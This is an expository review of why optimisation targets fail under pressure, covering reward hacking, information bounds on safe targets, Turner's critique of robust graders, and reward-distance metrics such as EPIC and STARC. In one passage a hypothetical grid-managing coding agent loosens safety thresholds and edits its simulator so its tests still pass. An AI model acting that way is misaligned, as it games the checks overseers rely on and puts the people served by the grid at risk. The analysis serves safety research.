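Even an exact target can lead to bad choices if the optimiser mispredicts what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result about predictions similar to the one Skalse and colleagues proved about rewards. If an imperfect model and the real world rank policies differently, and neither ranks all policies equally, then some policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. This again assumes that the optimiser can choose its actions with any probabilities.

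Small errors in the model do limited damage over short periods. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε on both sides if the planning horizon is at most

½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] steps.

With ε = 1, an error of one percentage point allows a horizon of 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

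This failure comes from the optimiser's imperfect predictions rather than from the target, so it doesn't refute Wentworth. But a developer who had found a True Name would still need to check the system's predictions.

### How much information a safe target has to carry

Another argument against robust targets concerns how much a designer would have to specify. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a target that scores outcomes, which the designer fixes before the AI system learns about its environment. The system then learns exactly what each plan would lead to and picks the plan with the highest average score.

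Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues think the hard part is that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

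They turn this into a lower bound on the mutual information between goal and target, meaning how many bits the target carries about what the designer wants. In their simplest case, a share s of outcomes is safe, each outcome has a probability p of turning out to be attainable, and the designer wants a safe result with probability at least v. The target then needs at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

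The part in square brackets is the amount required to make a safe outcome score highest often enough within one group of outcomes. It is multiplied by 1/p because the designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so he has to meet this requirement for all of them.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, v is 0.5 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. If p is one in 10^15, the bound is about 500 terabytes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a safe target is impractical, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured.

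Picking out a safe outcome takes far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits about the goal are enough to identify a safe one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe target might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is relevant only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

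The theorem's most important assumption for Wentworth is that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, a system that learned that flooding London is bad would learn nothing about flooding Paris. If the goal instead had an exact 800-bit formula, an 800-bit target could match it perfectly. The theorem assumes that no such formula exists, so it can't show that Wentworth is wrong to look for one.

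Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that grouping lowers the bound only a little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But if each group holds 1,000 outcomes and each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the bound in the half-megabyte example falls from about 4 million bits to about 4,000. The true figure is probably between the two, and larger groups could lower it further.

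They also assume that what is attainable reveals nothing about what is good, and that the designer never revises the target. They recommend studying targets that continue to learn from people during use, which the theorem doesn't cover. (Their other remedy, limiting the system's capability, is an optimiser constraint.)

### Turner's case against needing a robust target

Alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the search for such a target is a mistake. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A grader is anything that scores plans, and a robust one gives its highest score to a good plan even when a powerful system searches for the grader's mistakes.

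Turner compares two boys whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about plans his mother would rate highly. As he becomes cleverer, he finds plans that she rates highly by mistake, and eventually plans that exploit her judgement completely. The other cares about working hard. He has no reason to look for plans that would fool his mother, or himself, because such plans don't involve working hard.

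On this view, a system's values influence which plans it considers and carries out, but the system doesn't try to make those values register as strongly as possible. The values can therefore be imperfect, just as two pupils will probably both do well even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. Turner also expects a system that can think about its own thinking to avoid plans likely to mislead it. For example, a system that wants diamonds would reject a plan that it predicts will only trick it into believing it has made some.

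That last argument works only if the system can recognise the trick. If its idea of a diamond includes a certain kind of glass, it will make the glass without realising it has fooled itself. Turner's critics similarly argue that instilling exactly the right values may be as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. A system with somewhat wrong values might not manipulate a grader, but it could compete with people for resources.

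Training is also difficult because developers currently instil behaviour largely by rewarding it, and rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. The legal model that Sahoo and Shenk trained learned to produce citations and jargon instead of correct answers. Turner replies that developers would at most have to reward the right behaviour in situations that occur in training, which is much easier than scoring every conceivable plan correctly. He is right about that, but he supports the rest of his account with arguments and rough pseudocode, which don't establish that a highly capable system trained this way would keep the intended values.

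### What the disagreement is about

Wentworth disagrees with Marklund and colleagues about whether what people want has a short enough description, not about the mathematics. Wentworth hopes that it does, or that a short rule can point to it, while the 2026 theorem assumes that knowing the value of some outcomes reveals nothing about most others. Human preferences clearly have more structure than the theorem assumes, but they may not have enough for a True Name.

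Wentworth wants formulations that survive strong optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues model the system as an exact maximiser. Turner disagrees with both, because he thinks a system can be highly capable without searching for whatever scores highest. The practical advice from Skalse and colleagues is closer to Turner's view. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

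Turner's approach fails the exchange test. He would probably say that the test is misconceived, because he doesn't regard values as something to maximise. The result still matters to a designer who has to choose a target, because choosing that target doesn't by itself provide the protection.

Researchers could test part of Turner's claim by giving a trained system a growing range of plans, a few of which exploit a known flaw in the scores it was trained on. If the system chose those plans more often as the range grew, it would be behaving like the boy who cares only about his mother's ratings. If it recognised them and kept rejecting them, Turner's account would look much stronger.

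## Comparing candidate targets across the four failures

A designer who can't find a target that withstands all four failures has to choose between candidates with different weaknesses. The table shows how each main target property affects each failure, assuming that the target's other properties stay the same and that an exact maximiser pursues it.

| Target property | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
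|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, independent error | Helps: less of a high score is error | No effect: ordinary cases don't reveal errors at the extremes | No effect: coaching can raise a precise score too | Depends: a precise score can make faking pay better |
| Light-tailed error | Helps: huge overestimates are rarer | No effect: the target may still overrate every option past some point | No effect: an indicator can have light-tailed error | Depends: a cap limits what one fake earns, but agents choose their own errors |
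| Covers every feature that matters | Depends: each added measure brings its own error | Helps: no omitted feature to sacrifice | No effect: a feature's record can rise without the feature | Depends: fewer gaps, but more measures to game |
| Low scores for untested states | No effect: ordinary scores stay the same | Helps: if the designer can recognise such states | Depends: an action can raise the score within the tested range | Depends: a fake can look ordinary |
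| Set on the outcome, not an indicator | Depends: removes the indicator's error, but outcomes often include more luck | No effect: the outcome may be only part of the goal | Helps: raising the indicator alone earns nothing | Depends: agents may still corrupt the measurement |
| Nobody can alter the measurement | No effect: honest readings still contain error | No effect: an intact rule can overrate strange states | Helps: rules out tampering, though not coaching | Helps: closes one route, though others remain |
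| Little credit for what is easy to fake | Harms: gives up information | Depends: the optimiser may sacrifice a feature that earns no credit | Depends: what still earns credit may be an indicator | Helps: faking gains less |
| Noise in the score | Harms: more of a high score is error | No effect: the same states stay overrated | No effect: an indicator is still an indicator | Depends: the right amount can deter faking |

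When several failures are possible at once, a target needs a separate defence against each, because strength against one can't make up for weakness against another. A program that compares a model's final answer with the correct one has almost no regressional error. But as Wang and colleagues point out, such checkable rewards are narrow. These rewards ignore how the model reached its answer, so the model may guess and then invent the reasoning. A designer who wants sound proofs needs a target that covers the reasoning, which a more accurate answer checker won't provide.

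After finding a property that helps against one failure, the designer should check the rest of its row to see whether it makes any of the others worse. The table gives only the direction of each effect, so the designer still has to estimate the size.

Adding up the "helps" cells would be misleading, partly because the columns overlap. An adversary can exploit any of the other three failures, so the designer has to check the adversarial column against every weakness found in the other columns.

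### Picking the best of 100

Suppose an optimiser picks the best-scoring of 100 options whose goal values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for target A and 1.0 for target B. Both errors are normal and independent of the goal, unlike those in the earlier comparison of tails.

The calculation starts with the average highest value among n standard normal draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula that for the highest value becomes

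n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. For n = 100 the result is 2.51.

Target A's scores have a variance of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, so their standard deviation is 1.044 and the top score averages 2.51 × 1.044 = 2.62. The shrinkage formula then divides by 1.09, which gives an expected goal of 2.40. The two steps combine into one:

expected goal = 2.51 / √(variance of the scores).

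Target B's scores have a variance of 2, so its expected goal is 2.51/√2 = 1.77. Without gaming, A is clearly better.

Suppose people learn to game A but not B, and gaming adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation 2 to A's scores. The variance of A's scores rises to 1.09 + 4 = 5.09, and A's expected goal falls to 2.51/√5.09 = 1.11.

If p is the probability of gaming, A is worth 2.40 − 1.29p on average. This equals B's 1.77 when

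p = (2.40 − 1.77) / (2.40 − 1.11) ≈ 0.49.

A is the better choice below that probability and B above it. This result depends on gaming affecting only A. If the same gaming affected both targets, A would stay slightly ahead, at 1.11 against 1.02.

The example also shows how failures interact. Removing all of A's ordinary error would raise its expected goal from 2.40 to 2.51 if nobody games it, but only from 1.11 to 1.12 if people do. A designer therefore gains little by improving the exam's accuracy while applicants are gaming it heavily.

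A designer who can use both targets may be able to average them instead of choosing one. The plain average of A and B gives an expected goal value of 2.22 without gaming and 1.66 with it. This is better than either target alone when the probability of gaming is between about 24% and 80%.

### Why some pairs have no ranking

Without further assumptions, one target ranks above another only if it is at least as good against every failure and better against at least one. If target A is better against regressional failure and target B is better against adversarial failure, neither ranks above the other. A third target with A's accuracy and B's resistance to gaming would rank above both. An order like this, which leaves some pairs unranked, is called a partial order.

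Unranked pairs may be very common. If a separate coin toss decided which of two targets did better against each of the four failures, one target would win all four tosses only one time in eight. Real pairs can probably be ranked somewhat more often, since a careful designer tends to improve several properties together. The partial order is still useful for discarding any candidate that another beats on all four failures, before anyone has to argue about probabilities.

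### What a single score needs

To rank the remaining candidates, the designer has to judge how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. The figure of 49% applies if he cares only about the average goal value. If he mainly wants to avoid picking a worse-than-average option, target B is safer once the probability of gaming exceeds about 9%. B leads to such a pick about 1% of the time, while target A almost never does without gaming but does about 11% of the time with it. Designers who agree on all the facts about the targets could therefore still choose differently because they want to avoid different outcomes.

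Anyone scoring a target also has to state the optimisation pressure. In this example the switch comes at 49% whether the optimiser picks from ten options or ten thousand, because the expected goal value under each target is proportional to the same average highest value. With other kinds of error, the ranking can change as selection gets stricter, as it did between the heavy-tailed target and the normal one.

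KL divergence alone is not an adequate measure of optimisation pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimisation. A system can also move a long way from its starting behaviour in directions that affect neither the target nor the goal, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, well-aimed shift. Comparisons between targets therefore need to report the optimisation method as well as the KL divergence.

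How fast a system learns from a target can matter too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still train a system arbitrarily more slowly than a much less accurate reward model would. This happens when the system's likely answers get scores too close together to give it a useful signal. After a fixed amount of training, the less accurate target may therefore have produced the better system. An exact maximiser wouldn't have this problem, so which target is better again depends on the optimiser.

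The probabilities are the weakest part of any such score. Gaming becomes more likely as the reward grows, and extremal failure becomes more likely as the search widens, so a probability estimated under weak optimisation pressure may be far too low. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether we can rely on a prior to predict the problems with proposals that somebody has optimised to look good according to that prior. The same doubt applies to a designer's estimate of how likely their own target is to fail.

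### The case for a single number

The best argument for comparing targets by a single number comes from measures of the distance between two reward functions, where a reward function scores each step from one state to the next. If the distance between target and goal limits the loss under every policy, the designer doesn't need to know which failure will occur, how likely it is or how strong the optimiser will be.

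Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Two reward functions can have very different scores and still recommend the same behaviour. For example, a game might give points for entering a good position and take them back when the player leaves. EPIC first removes such differences. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two reward functions over a chosen range of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

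√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

Regret is the amount of the goal that a system loses by following the best policy for the target instead of the best policy for the goal. Gleave and colleagues prove that it is at most

16K × (size of the goal's rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. K must be large enough that, at any time, neither of the two best policies takes any step more than K times as often as that step appears in the coverage distribution.

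The bound shrinks to zero with the distance, but it can be extremely loose. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, where every reward is +1 or −1 and γ is 0.9, K can be as high as 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 if the coverage distribution treats all steps equally. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and the bound then allows a loss of about 4,500 or more. No two policies in that environment can differ by more than 20, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

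Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC compares the loss with the size of the rewards, when the designer cares about how much the system could have gained or lost. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove more of the differences that don't affect behaviour, rescale the two reward functions and measure the distance d between them. For a given environment, there are constants U and L with two properties. If the target rates one policy at least as highly as another, switching to it costs at most

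U × d × (best possible goal return − worst possible goal return).

For some such pair of policies, the loss from switching is at least L × d times the same range. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The guarantee covers every pair of policies in that environment, so it applies however the optimiser works and whenever it stops. If the distance is zero, the target and goal rank all policies identically. Apart from trivial cases, this is the only way a target and goal can be unhackable.

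Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment, since regret is zero where actions make no difference. STARC metrics avoid this problem because each is defined for one particular environment. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC metric.

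### What the bounds require

The theorems for STARC assume finitely many states and actions, one environment and a single agent. Applying them also requires the goal itself, written as a reward function. Gleave and colleagues concede that a direct comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest measuring the distance to a good stand-in instead. But suppose the stand-in may be 0.05 from the goal. A target 0.10 from the stand-in could then be 0.05 to 0.15 from the goal, and one 0.15 from the stand-in could be 0.10 to 0.20 from it, so the designer can't tell which target is closer. They also suggest that when learned reward functions form clusters, a larger cluster is more likely to be right. That is doubtful if the models learned from the same data or share blind spots, as panels of AI judges often do.

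Relying on one environment is a limitation if the system will later work in another. EPIC avoids depending on the environment, but to do so it scores steps that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function gives inaccurate values for such steps because they lie outside its training data.

Even in a fixed environment with a known goal, two targets at the same distance can lead to different results. Suppose there are three plans:

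| Plan | Goal | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Targets C and D both have a correlation of 0.76 with the goal and a distance of 0.35 from it. An exact maximiser of C picks plan 1, worth 10, while one of D picks plan 2, worth 5. If plan 1 becomes unavailable, the maximiser of C switches to plan 3, worth nothing, and D becomes the better target. Gleave and colleagues use a ranking like C's to argue against judging a target by one policy trained on it. The example also counts against judging a target by distance alone, because the distance reflects mistakes about policies that the optimiser may never choose. Karwowski and colleagues measured the angle between target and goal, which is a STARC metric, and still had to measure the optimisation pressure and the fall in the goal separately.

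The constants U and L cause a further problem. All STARC metrics agree up to a constant factor, but they can still rank targets in different orders. One metric could put two targets at 0.10 and 0.15, and another could put them at 0.20 and 0.08, even if the two never differ by more than a factor of two.

Estimates from samples can also be far from the true distance. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances in a simulated robot-arm task, on a scale from 0 to 2. They got 0.90 for a reward function equivalent to the true one, where the correct distance is 0. They attribute the error to noise, which they think makes every distance larger. But they got 1.71 for the opposite reward function, where the correct distance is 2, so the noise seems to have pulled both estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated reward functions. The estimates still put the reward functions in the correct order.

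Readers should also check the scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and describes reward functions 0.5 apart as roughly unrelated. But by the paper's formula, a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

These measures only partly address the objection to single scores. They replace the weights with a worst case over all policies, which is reasonable when the designer knows the goal and the environment but has no idea what the optimiser will do. The designer still needs probabilities when the target itself may change. In the best-of-100 example, target A is 0.15 from the goal without gaming and 0.53 with gaming, while B is 0.38 from it either way. The distances rank the targets correctly in each case, but the designer has to decide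 how likely gaming is. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

### The record an assessor should leave

Any overall ranking depends on assumptions, so an assessor should write them down for whoever uses the target next. A record for target A might read as follows.

| Entry | Target A |
|---|---|
| Failures considered | Regressional and adversarial. Nobody has examined extremal or causal failure. |
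| Optimiser assumed | Picks the top score of 100 options, once a year |
| Evidence on regressional failure | Repeated measurements put the error's standard deviation at 0.3 |
| Evidence on adversarial failure | No gaming in past records, but nobody then had a reason to game |
| Weights | 20% chance of gaming; only the average goal value matters |
| Review if | The scores' standard deviation exceeds 1.3, the optimiser changes, or the target becomes public |

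The record should distinguish "not examined" from "no effect". An assessor may otherwise fill an empty cell with a result that doesn't apply to it. For example, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* states that its results on tails assume no malicious players, so they aren't evidence about gaming.

Benchmark accuracy is also weak evidence for most cells. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found some weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. However, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models' reported scores didn't correlate with the performance of systems trained on them. Testing the target under the intended optimiser gives better evidence, if the designer has the resources to do it.

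The signs that prompt a review should be specific enough for someone else to check. Target A's scores have a standard deviation of 1.04 without gaming and 2.26 with it. A standard deviation above 1.3 among 100 scores would almost never happen by chance, so it is a good reason to suspect gaming before choosing anything. If the chance of gaming is 49% and the designer switches to B whenever he sees this sign, the expected value of his goal rises from 1.77 to about 2.10, at least until people learn to game B. The check could miss a few successful cheats among many honest applicants, because they might not widen the spread enough.

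A fall in overall performance shouldn't be the only trigger for stopping the optimiser. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on rewards computed from images, describes cases in which task success rises while one specific kind of failure increases. An assessor who watches only the average would miss the increase. The record should therefore name the failures that would matter most and say who will count them, how often, and what number would stop the optimiser.
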